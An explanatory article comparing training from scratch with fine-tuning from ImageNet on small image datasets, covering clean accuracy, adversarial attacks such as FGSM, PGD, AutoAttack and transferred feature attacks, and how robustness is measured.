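# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in image classifiers trained from scratch on small datasets

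## Two ways to start training, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. The classifiers here are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with some set of weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs agree with the labels on a collection of example images. With only a few thousand examples, the starting weights matter a great deal. In *training from scratch*, the developer draws them at random and trains the network only on the target dataset. In *fine-tuning*, the developer starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and continues training it on the target dataset.

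The choice of how to start training affects both *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and *adversarial robustness*, how well it classifies images that an attacker has altered to make it fail. A gain in one can come with a loss in the other, and the size of the loss depends on what the attacker knows about the network.

### What counts as a small dataset

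No official threshold separates small datasets from large ones. These are the ones that come up most often in work on this question:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Training images in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 20 | 2,040 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | about 30 | 5,994 |
| MIT Indoor Scenes | 67 | 80 | about 5,400 |
| Stanford 40 Actions | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
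| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 100 | 12,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The count of 20 training images per class for the flower dataset comes from merging the 10 training and 10 validation images listed in the TensorFlow dataset catalogue. That leaves 6,149 images for testing, three times as many as for training. The bird dataset is hard because some of its species look alike, and a network gets only about 30 photographs of each. Wah, Branson and colleagues note in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that even expert bird watchers struggle to tell many sparrow species apart.

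Unlike the other datasets, CIFAR-10 is small mainly in the size of its images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives exactly 5,000 training images for each class, 250 times as many as Flowers-102 has. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), while a bird photograph cropped to the usual 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10 because training on it takes little compute, but the results may not carry over to a dataset with 20 large photographs per class.

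Two of these datasets also favour fine-tuning because a network pre-trained on ImageNet may already have trained on some of the test photographs. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, took all the Stanford Dogs pictures from ImageNet. Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that its images also overlap with ImageNet.

### Training schemes

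A network can be divided into two parts. A stack of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class. The classes in an ImageNet network's final layer don't match those in a dataset of birds or flowers, so anyone who reuses the network for such a dataset replaces that layer with a new one that has random weights.

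What happens to the rest is a matter of choice. The most cautious option is to freeze it and train only the new layer, which gives a *linear classifier* on frozen features. In *full fine-tuning* every weight can move, usually in small steps. Nothing in plain fine-tuning holds the weights near their starting values, apart from the habit of stopping early, and Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, found that some of them drift a long way. The usual safeguard against overfitting (memorising the training images) makes this worse, because it penalises large weights and so pulls every weight towards zero. They proposed to pull the weights back towards the pre-trained values instead. Their method, L2-SP, adds this penalty to the training loss:

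$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert \theta_S-\theta_S^{0}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \theta_N\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta_S$ stands for the weights in the reused layers, $\theta_S^0$ for their values after pre-training, and $\theta_N$ for the weights of the new last layer. The new layer's weights have no pre-trained values to return to, so they get the ordinary pull towards zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each pull.

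One can object that weights are the wrong thing to hold still. Networks contain a lot of redundancy, and two sets of weights can differ widely and still compute nearly the same features. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, therefore penalise a change in what the layers output. In its simplest form the penalty for a training image $x$ is

$$\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert f_l(x,\theta)-f_l(x,\theta^{0})\rVert_2^2$$

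where $f_l(x,\theta)$ is the output of layer $l$ (its activations) in the network under training, $f_l(x,\theta^0)$ is the output of the same layer in the pre-trained network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The original version also gives each channel of a layer its own weight: it switches the channel off in the pre-trained network, measures how much the loss on that image rises, and protects the channels whose removal does the most harm. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, whose comparison of all these schemes matters later, define DELTA by the simpler formula.

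DELTA starts from pre-trained weights, but a network can also start from random weights and use the same penalty to learn to match the pre-trained network's activations. Chin and colleagues built their defence on this second approach, called feature distillation.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Suppose a network classifies an image $x$ correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a second image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that has valid pixel values and that the network misclassifies. The distance is usually the largest change to any pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is called the *perturbation budget*.

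Readers need to know the scale of the pixel values to interpret a budget. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, give a budget of 0.5 but no scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that budget would let an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, yet their CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch kept 57% accuracy under a white-box attack. They almost certainly mean half of one level out of 255, which is so small that saving the image as an ordinary file would round much of the change away. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, allow a budget of 0.4 and state that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their budget is nearly thirteen times 8/255, and a change that large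 is easily visible.

Why should tiny changes work at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answer with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The budget per pixel stays fixed while the effect grows with $n$. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a change of a single level in every value shifts the sum by about 590 times the average weight. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turn it into an attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

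$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The loss $L$ is a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer on image $x$ with true label $y$. The sign of its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. FGSM moves every value the full allowed distance in the direction that increases the loss, in one step.

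A real network is only roughly linear, so one big step can overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

At step $t$, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, moves each value by the step size $\eta$, and then applies $\Pi_\epsilon$, which takes any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ and sets it to the nearest value within that limit. The attack often starts from a random point within the same limit. PGD-10 is the attack with ten steps.

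To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. They found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers, and took this as a sign that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find a much worse perturbation.

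PGD seems to measure robustness correctly for many networks, but not for all. Croce and Hein give two ways in which it fails. A fixed step size can leave it stuck, and the standard loss can go flat when a network is extremely confident, so that the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. They show the second failure with a published CIFAR-10 defence that had looked robust only because PGD failed in this way. Dividing all the network's class scores by a constant changed none of its decisions, but it restored the gradient and let PGD succeed.

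Croce and Hein's remedy, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the standard loss and one with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries out changes and checks the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. It uses no gradients, so it still works when the loss is flat. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They call it a minimal test, not a definitive one. It is now the common way to compare defenses. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the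 public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank more than 120 defended models. A robust accuracy measured with PGD-10 alone is less reliable than one measured with AutoAttack, and one measured with FGSM is less reliable than either.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

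The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$. The largest change to any pixel value, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, can be at most $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data source $\mathcal{D}$, or in practice over the training set. The developer then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize this average. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

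In adversarial training, the developer takes a small batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats with the next batch. The attack must be rerun each time because old perturbations become less effective as the weights change. With ten attack steps per update, training takes about eleven times as much computation. It also usually lowers clean accuracy, for reasons covered in a later section. Adversarial training can start from random weights or from a network trained on ImageNet, and the latter is called *adversarial fine-tuning*.

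### Three attackers

All the attacks above except Square Attack need gradients, which are computed using a network's weights. The result depends heavily on which network's weights the attacker has.

A *white-box* attacker has the weights of the network under attack. This assumption is pessimistic unless someone has stolen or published the network, but it is the right one for measuring how robust the network itself is.

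The attacker in Chin and colleagues' work has only the public ImageNet model from which the developer may have started. In this *transferred attack*, the attacker computes perturbations on the public model and hopes that they also work on the private network. The scenario is realistic, since anyone can download the popular ImageNet models. It also favors training from scratch, because a network that never used the public weights has less in common with the public model.

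An attacker willing to do more work trains a *surrogate model*, a stand-in trained for the same task as the target, and uses it to compute the perturbations. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, study this case for medical images, with an attacker who cannot query the target. The surrogate may differ from the target in its architecture, training images and starting weights, and each difference can weaken the attack. The public ImageNet model is, strictly speaking, also a surrogate, but it has not been trained for the target's task.

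A white-box attacker can use any attack available to other attackers, including transferred perturbations, so a network's true white-box robustness can never exceed its robustness to transferred attacks. The gap can be wide. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred ones. If measured accuracy is higher under a white-box attack than under transferred ones, the white-box attack was too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues' results show a small discrepancy of this kind. Their adversarially trained digit classifier misclassified 17.9% of images under white-box FGSM and 19.6% when the perturbations came from an older network.

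### Four measures, and how they can disagree

*Robust accuracy* is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Attack success rate* is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Zhang and colleagues use a *decline ratio*, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. They prefer it for comparing networks whose clean accuracies differ widely.

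If an image that the network already got wrong counts as lost, the decline ratio equals the attack success rate, and

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

So a low attack success rate does not guarantee a high robust accuracy. Take two invented networks and 1,000 test images:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 500 | 900 |
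| Turned into errors by the attack | 50 | 360 |
| Still correct under attack | 450 | 540 |
| Clean accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Attack success rate (and decline ratio) | 10% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 54% |

A looks four times as safe as B by attack success rate, but B has higher robust accuracy. B is therefore the better choice for a user who wants correct labels, even under attack. A program that answers "cat" for every image has an attack success rate of zero because no attack can change its answer.

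Chin and colleagues measured a network similar to network A. It was trained from scratch on Stanford 40 Actions, and the attack success rate was only 5.82% when the attacker had just the public ImageNet model and a budget of 0.4. But the network's clean accuracy was 51.90%, so it labelled about 49% of the attacked images correctly.

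## Why training from scratch on few images lowers clean accuracy

A ResNet-18, a common 18-layer architecture, reached a clean accuracy of 51.90% on Stanford 40 Actions when trained from scratch. When Chin and colleagues started the same architecture from ImageNet weights and used DELTA, it reached 77.69%. These and all the accuracies below are clean accuracies after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Training images per class | From scratch | Linear classifier on frozen ImageNet features | Plain fine-tuning | DELTA |
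|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford 40 Actions | 100 | 51.90% | 73.64% | 77.19% | 77.69% |
| MIT Indoor Scenes | 80 | 59.93% | 72.54% | 75.37% | 78.36% |
| Stanford Dogs | 100 | 70.77% | 84.22% | 81.84% | 84.39% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | about 30 | 69.76% | 67.02% | 77.67% | 78.75% |
| Flowers-102 | 20 | 87.38% | 88.52% | 95.71% | 95.90% |

The number of images per class doesn't predict how far training from scratch trails DELTA. The gap is 26 points on the action photographs, which have 100 images per class, and less than 9 on the flowers, which have 20. A likely reason is that pictures of one flower species look alike, while two photographs of people cooking may have almost nothing in common. *A Comparative Study of Custom CNNs, Pre-trained Models, and Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning gained most on datasets with a lot of variation within each class, which fits this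 explanation.

The dog results overstate the benefit of pre-training on ImageNet, since all the dog pictures come from it. A linear classifier on frozen ImageNet features reaches 84.22% on the dogs, almost the same as DELTA. With birds, the same approach does slightly worse than training from scratch. Pre-training evidently helps on the birds only when further training adapts the features.

### What the ImageNet weights supply

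Early layers are usually thought to detect edges and textures, and later layers to combine these into parts such as wheels or beaks, with most of these features being useful for any photograph. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) point out in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that a randomly initialised network has to learn all of these features from the target dataset. The features do seem to be general. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), networks pre-trained on ImageNet classified wildlife photographs better than networks pre-trained on Snapshot Serengeti, even though Snapshot Serengeti consists of wildlife pictures much closer to the test images.

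Which layers gain most from pre-training seems to depend on the target task. Zhang and colleagues compared the activations of fine-tuned and from-scratch networks and found them more alike in the bottom layers than overall. This suggests that a network can learn usable edge and texture detectors from a modest dataset, and that a lack of images hurts more in the higher layers. But Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that the lowest layers mattered most for photographs of the retina. They copied pre-trained weights into the first few layers of a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18), randomised the rest, and counted the training steps needed to reach a set performance. The lowest layers gave most of the speed-up, with the largest single gain from the first layer. Hand-built stripe detectors worked as well in that layer as pre-trained weights.

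These findings are compatible. Only low-level features carry over to eye scans, where a beak detector is useless. But ImageNet has 59 classes of birds, so the higher layers of a network trained on it can also help classify birds.

Pre-trained weights also have a good scale, quite apart from any features. Each layer multiplies the signal it receives, so weights that are slightly too large or too small can make the signal, and the gradients used for training, swell or fade over dozens of layers. To isolate this effect, Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the pre-trained ones, which destroys the features and keeps the scale. Training sped up considerably. Performance improved too when they used only 10,000 retinal images. They measured it by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one:

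| Starting weights (ResNet-50, 10,000 retinal images) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 93.3% |
| Random weights with the pre-trained scale | 94.4% |
| Pre-trained weights | 94.8% |

So the scale alone recovered about three quarters of a small gap. It would probably recover a smaller share for birds or indoor scenes, where the features themselves matter more.

Training from scratch is also slower. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) reports that, averaged over its datasets, an Inception v4 network needed 26 epochs (passes through the training images) to get close to its best accuracy when it started from ImageNet weights, and 444 when it started from random ones. A developer who gives both the same short schedule will therefore underrate training from scratch. Training for longer easily fixes the slow start, but with very few images it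 doesn't close the accuracy gap.

### Why a few thousand images are not enough

With 200 output classes for the bird dataset, ResNet-18 has about 11.3 million weights, or about 1,900 per training photograph, compared with about nine per photograph on ImageNet. With so many weights, the network can fit the bird labels in a vast number of ways, many of which rely on incidental details of the training photographs, such as a particular branch or patch of sky. Training finds one of the solutions reachable from the starting weights. When the network starts from ImageNet weights, many of the solutions it can easily reach use features that already work on a million other photographs. A network that starts from random weights must learn to distinguish plumage from background using the training images alone, and 30 pictures of a species may not be enough.

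The linear classifier avoids most of this problem because it has few weights to learn, about 100,000 for the birds, or 17 per photograph. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a linear layer on frozen ResNet-18 features reaches 98.1% accuracy with only 30 training images. According to the book, part of this is an unfair advantage, because ImageNet already includes the target classes, cats and several types of vehicle.

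He and colleagues observed the overfitting directly, though in object detection rather than classification. They trained detectors on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and scored them by average precision (AP), on a scale of 0 to 100. With 118,000 training images and a short schedule, a detector trained from scratch scored 36.8, against 40.3 for one pre-trained on ImageNet. On a schedule three times as long it caught up, scoring 41.3 against 41.1. It also drew level with 35,000 images and with 10,000, even though the training settings were chosen to suit the pre-trained detector. With 3,500 images it fell well behind, scoring 9.3 against 16.0. With 1,000 images it scored 3.5 against 9.9, and a search for better settings raised its score only to 5.4. The from-scratch detector fitted those 1,000 images just as well as the pre-trained one did, but what it learned didn't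 carry over to new images.

Ten thousand images is not a general threshold, because a COCO image contains about seven labelled objects, so 10,000 images supply some 70,000 examples. He and colleagues also tried PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but only about 2.3 objects in each. On that dataset, the from-scratch detector never caught up with the pre-trained one (77.6 against 82.7). A bird photograph has only one label, so 10,000 of them supply just 10,000 examples.

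Chin and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size on classification by removing images at random from every class:

| Dataset | Scratch, all images | Scratch, 66% | Scratch, 33% | DELTA, all images | DELTA, 66% | DELTA, 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 51.90% | 40.73% | 24.51% | 77.69% | 75.52% | 70.72% |
| Indoor scenes | 59.93% | 52.61% | 37.54% | 78.36% | 75.30% | 70.97% |
| Dogs | 70.77% | 64.03% | 44.98% | 84.39% | 83.58% | 81.80% |
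| Birds | 69.76% | 56.47% | 26.10% | 78.75% | 73.04% | 63.41% |
| Flowers | 87.38% | 80.60% | 62.73% | 95.90% | 94.23% | 90.11% |

Within each dataset, accuracy depends heavily on the number of images. With 33% of the images, or about ten photographs per bird species, the gap on birds grows from 9 points to 37. On every dataset except birds, DELTA with a third of the images beats training from scratch with all of them. However, the from-scratch settings were the same at every dataset size, and smaller datasets probably need stronger safeguards against overfitting, so some of the accuracy loss at 33% may be avoidable.

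Chin and colleagues' results give little sign that a smaller network helps, which suggests that having too many weights is not the whole problem. When trained from scratch, MobileNetV2, with roughly a fifth as many weights as ResNet-18, stayed within three points of it on every dataset and beat it on three of them. The much larger ResNet-101 scored between one and three points higher than ResNet-18 on four datasets and nearly two points lower on the flowers. A larger network helps more when it starts from ImageNet weights. With DELTA, which uses those weights, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 by 7.5 points on the dogs and almost 5 on the actions.

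Network size mattered more for the retinal images. With 5,000 of them, Raghu and colleagues got an AUC of 92.2% from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 94.6% from a pre-trained one. Two simpler networks, about a third of the size, reached 93.6% from scratch and gained at most 0.3 points from pre-training. *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025) extends this to very small networks. As the networks got smaller, ImageNet weights helped less on pictures in styles absent from the training set, and eventually hurt performance.

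### Where the gap closes

Plenty of labelled images can close it. On CIFAR-10, with its 5,000 training images per class, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 95.44% from scratch and 95.54% after fine-tuning. The tie may depend on the network and the training settings, however. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, trained a compact network, EfficientNet-B0, on enlarged versions of the same images and still found a gap after 100 epochs:

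| Dataset | Training images per class | ImageNet weights, up to 20 epochs | Scratch, up to 20 epochs | Scratch, up to 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,500 | 97.35% | 91.97% | 94.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 450 | 86.13% | 71.23% | 76.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 450 | 78.08% | 57.43% | 60.54% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes, and its gap after long training is about 10 points, compared with 3 for CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so its gap of 17.5 points is inflated in the same way as the gap for the dogs. Shahriar ran each setting only once and didn't tune the weight decay (the pull of all weights towards zero) for the random start.

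On large medical datasets, training from scratch performs about as well as starting from ImageNet weights. On about 250,000 retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an AUC of 96.4% from scratch and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. On 223,000 chest X-rays, the from-scratch version was slightly ahead for three of five conditions and slightly behind for the other two. The retinal gap shrank from 2.4 points at 5,000 images to 0.4 at 50,000, so the medical subject matter is at most part of the reason the gap is so small on the full datasets.

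Pre-training on ImageNet adds little accuracy when a task depends on distinctions that ImageNet doesn't teach. Kornblith and colleagues found almost no benefit from pre-training on two datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images each. Inception v4 reached 92.7% on Stanford Cars from scratch and 93.3% after fine-tuning, and 88.8% and 89.0% on a dataset of aircraft. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than Stanford Cars does, but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, whereas Stanford Cars has 196 makes and models. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning to tell one saloon from another. On the aircraft, training from scratch matched fine-tuning with only 16 images per class, although Kornblith and colleagues chose the settings with a larger validation set than anyone with so few images would have.

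Medieval handwriting differs even more from ImageNet. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), the best from-scratch method reached 77.25% accuracy on 600 images of Latin manuscripts, against 75.21% for fine-tuning an ImageNet network. Fine-tuning was more accurate on 560 photographs of skin lesions (75.92% against 69.70%) and on 500 satellite images (94.22% against 91.98%), although the from-scratch network could use all 13 colour bands of the satellite images and an ImageNet network takes only three.

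### How much of the gap comes from the training recipe

Developers often train from scratch with settings that suit large datasets, which can lower accuracy a lot. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 50 images per class from CIFAR-10. It reached about 46% accuracy with the usual learning rate (the size of the training steps) and weight decay, and about 58% with the best combination. Small datasets needed smaller steps, smaller batches and often far stronger weight decay. The best settings are easy to miss because they lay close to others at which training failed completely.

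Tuning the training settings helps even more on birds. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reaches 53.24% accuracy with default settings and 70.79% after a search for better ones. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reaches 65.80% with tuning, compared with a published baseline of 37.20% on the same images. Comparing a fine-tuned model with that baseline would overstate the benefit of ImageNet pretraining by almost 29 points.

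Chin and colleagues searched for good fine-tuning settings on each dataset but used a single recipe for every from-scratch network. This seems to favor fine-tuning, but the from-scratch recipe was a good one. Its weight decay was 50 times the common default and within the range that Brigato and colleagues' search had selected, and it ran for about 960 passes through the bird photographs. It reached 69.76%, higher than the tuned 65.80% for the same architecture. Most of the 9-point gap on birds is therefore probably real, at least at the usual image size. Neither benchmark includes the action or indoor photographs, where the gap is widest and where a search might recover more accuracy.

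Chin and colleagues raised from-scratch accuracy noticeably by adding dropout, which switches off random features during training, and weight averaging, which combines the weights from many points late in training. On most datasets, though, it stayed well below DELTA's accuracy. Higher resolution also helps. A second round of training on bird photographs at 448 by 448 pixels raised the accuracy of the tuned ResNet-50 in *Image Classification with Small Datasets* from 71.44% to 80.57%. This is close to the 81.95% that Chin and colleagues got from DELTA with the same architecture, though DELTA might also have gained from larger images.

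The fairest test of the training recipe is to tune it separately for fine-tuning and for training from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues did this for 16 networks on 12 datasets, searching over learning rate and weight decay for each method, with higher ranges of both for training from scratch. Fine-tuning was still more accurate in 189 of the 192 cases, though sometimes by less than a percentage point, as on the cars and aircraft datasets.

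## How attacks on a public ImageNet model carry over to fine-tuned networks

A developer who fine-tunes a classifier can keep the finished weights secret, but the starting weights are usually public. Most people start from the same few models, so an attacker can often guess which one the developer used. Rezaei and Liu (2019) point out in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* that, for tasks such as classifying flowers, a Google tutorial suggested starting from Inception V3 and Microsoft's toolkit suggested ResNet-18.

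An attacker who has only the public model can't see the private network's training images or outputs. In *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the attacker does know what kind of task the private network does, which is usually obvious from the product. *ReMoS* compares the situation to a flaw in a shared software library. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL caused severe security problems in many applications built on that library, and anyone can search public code for such flaws.

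Researchers still study this attacker. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attackers download a public encoder (the part of a network that produces features) and use it to craft perturbations that fool any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) makes the same assumption but sets a harder goal, counting an attack as successful only if the network gives the label the attacker chose. The measurements below use easier goals, so they give little evidence of how well an attacker could force a chosen label.

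### Pushing one feature to an extreme value

Rezaei and Liu's attack exploits the simplest kind of reuse, training a linear classifier on a public model's frozen features. The model's last feature layer has a few hundred or a few thousand units, each of which outputs one number. For each class, the new classifier multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results to get a score. It then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities.

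Normally many units contribute to each score. Suppose instead that an image sets one unit to a large value $a$ and all the others to zero, and that there are only two classes, which give this unit the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The scores are then $w_1a$ and $w_2a$, and softmax gives class 1 the probability

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1-w_2)a}}$$

If $w_1$ is even slightly larger than $w_2$, a big enough $a$ brings this probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes. For example, with made-up weights of $w_1=0.02$ and $w_2=0.01$, class 1 gets a probability of 56% at $a=24$ and 99.995% at $a=1{,}000$. The score keeps growing linearly with the feature, and nothing in a linear classifier lowers its confidence when the feature's value is far outside anything in the training images.

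The attacker doesn't need to know the new weights, because whichever class has the largest weight for the chosen unit will get the highest score. The attacker computes gradients through the public model and changes the image's pixels step by step, so that the chosen unit rises towards 1,000 while the others stay at zero. If the classifier assigns the resulting image to a class the attacker doesn't want, the attacker can try another unit. The same collection of images should work against every classifier that reuses the same frozen layers, whatever its task, which is why Rezaei and Liu call the attack target-agnostic.

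The attack was tested on face recognition, where the aim was to get past a system that accepts a face only if it recognises someone with high confidence. The system was built from a public network trained on 2,622 people, with its feature layers frozen and a new last layer trained to recognise 5 to 20 other people.

| People to recognise | Accuracy on real faces | Crafted images accepted with at least 99% confidence | Average attempts to trigger every person |
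|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.12% | 87.82% | 48 |
| 10 | 98.43% | 83.07% | 150 |
| 15 | 97.16% | 82.05% | 323 |
| 20 | 96.87% | 79.16% | 413 |

The first crafted image therefore had a good chance of being accepted as someone in the system, but being accepted as a particular person took many more tries. The five-person system also accepted photographs of strangers 12.60% of the time, so not every success is due to the attack.

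Limiting queries is a common defense that works well against attackers who have to learn from a system's answers. Rezaei and Liu compared their method with Zoo, an attack that estimates gradients from a network's outputs. Zoo reached 76.12% after careful tuning and needed more than a million queries to the private network. Their own attack ran entirely on the public copy and queried the private network once, to submit the finished image.

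Adding a class for unknown faces stopped every photograph of a stranger, but 78.24% of the crafted images still got through. Training on more examples of unknown faces reduced that figure to 41.40%, but also lowered accuracy on real faces to 87.72%.

A much simpler check is to reject any image that pushes a unit above about 50, though Rezaei and Liu warn that this might also turn away some genuine faces. In ordinary face photographs the largest unit value averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22, so the attack's target of 1,000 is easy to spot. The attack rarely worked with smaller targets, succeeding for only 0.0007% of the crafted images at a target of 50 and 0.27% at 200.

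These images also differ from the usual adversarial examples because the attack starts from a blank picture, has no perturbation budget, and doesn't have to produce anything that looks like a face. Such images are enough to fool an unattended login system, but they don't show that an attacker could alter a photograph of a sparrow within a set limit and make a fine-tuned network misclassify it.

### Against networks that have moved all their weights

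Frozen features are the easiest case for the attacker, because the public copy and the private network compute the same features. Full fine-tuning changes them. Rezaei and Liu retrained progressively more of the existing layers and found that the attack became weaker but still worked. Accuracy on real faces also fell because the dataset was small, and they concluded that retraining more layers was not an effective defence. Stacking three new layers on top of the frozen ones, instead of one, only reduced the attack's success rate at 99% confidence from 87.82% to 85.67%.

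Chin and colleagues adapted the attack to ordinary photographs. They start from a test image and take 40 gradient steps on the public ImageNet model, pushing the first unit of its last feature layer towards 1,000 while keeping the change to every pixel within the budget. They then feed the result to a private ResNet-18 trained on one of five small datasets. Any wrong label counts as a success, at any confidence. This is much easier to achieve than 99% confidence, so the unit may not need to get anywhere near 1,000.

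Plain fine-tuning left the networks vulnerable to the attack, but the success rate varied widely across the five datasets. It was 14.07% on the flowers, 73.75% on the action photographs and 89.36% on the dogs. Against networks trained from scratch on the same datasets, the success rate stayed between 3.00% and 6.73%.

The contrast makes sense because the perturbation strengthens whatever visual pattern the public model's first unit responds to. A fine-tuned network began with that same unit, and training on a few thousand images may not have changed it much. There is no particular reason to expect a network that started from random weights to contain a unit that responds to the same pattern.

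L2-SP and DELTA are unlikely to protect the private network, since they keep it closer to the attacker's copy of the public model than plain fine-tuning does. A linear classifier on frozen features is closer still, and Rezaei and Liu designed their attack for that case.

It is less clear why the dogs should be so much easier to attack than the flowers. Fine-tuning has little to change for the dogs, because their pictures come from ImageNet, but it may have to change a flower network more, because ImageNet has very few classes of flower. The flower network also classifies nearly all clean images correctly, and it may do so with a wide enough margin that disturbing a few features doesn't change the answer. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

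A separate measurement suggests that the high rates are not specific to one group's setup. *ReMoS*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested the same kind of attack on fine-tuned image classifiers and found that 58.01% of the flaws carried over from the public model. A different attack, which chooses perturbations based on the units they activate, carried over 52.58% of the time.

### What a budget of 0.4 means

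Chin and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of 0.4, about thirteen times the usual 8/255. The attacker could therefore raise every black pixel to 0.4 and lower every white one to 0.6, leaving a fifth of the picture's contrast.

The paper states its limit of 0.4 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, so the real limit is probably 0.4. However, programs that use ImageNet models usually standardise the pixels before the network receives them, dividing each value by roughly 0.225. If the program applied the limit after that step, the real limit would be about 0.09, or 23 levels out of 255, which is still almost three times 8/255.

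The large perturbation budget makes the from-scratch result more impressive, since these networks kept at least 93% of their correct answers under a perturbation that could do a lot of visible damage to the images. Some of their few errors may have had nothing to do with the public model, because strong noise of any sort will make a classifier get some images wrong. For the fine-tuned networks, the budget makes the result harder to interpret. The attack succeeded 89.36% of the time with a visible perturbation and would presumably succeed less often with an invisible one, but how much less often can't be inferred from this result.

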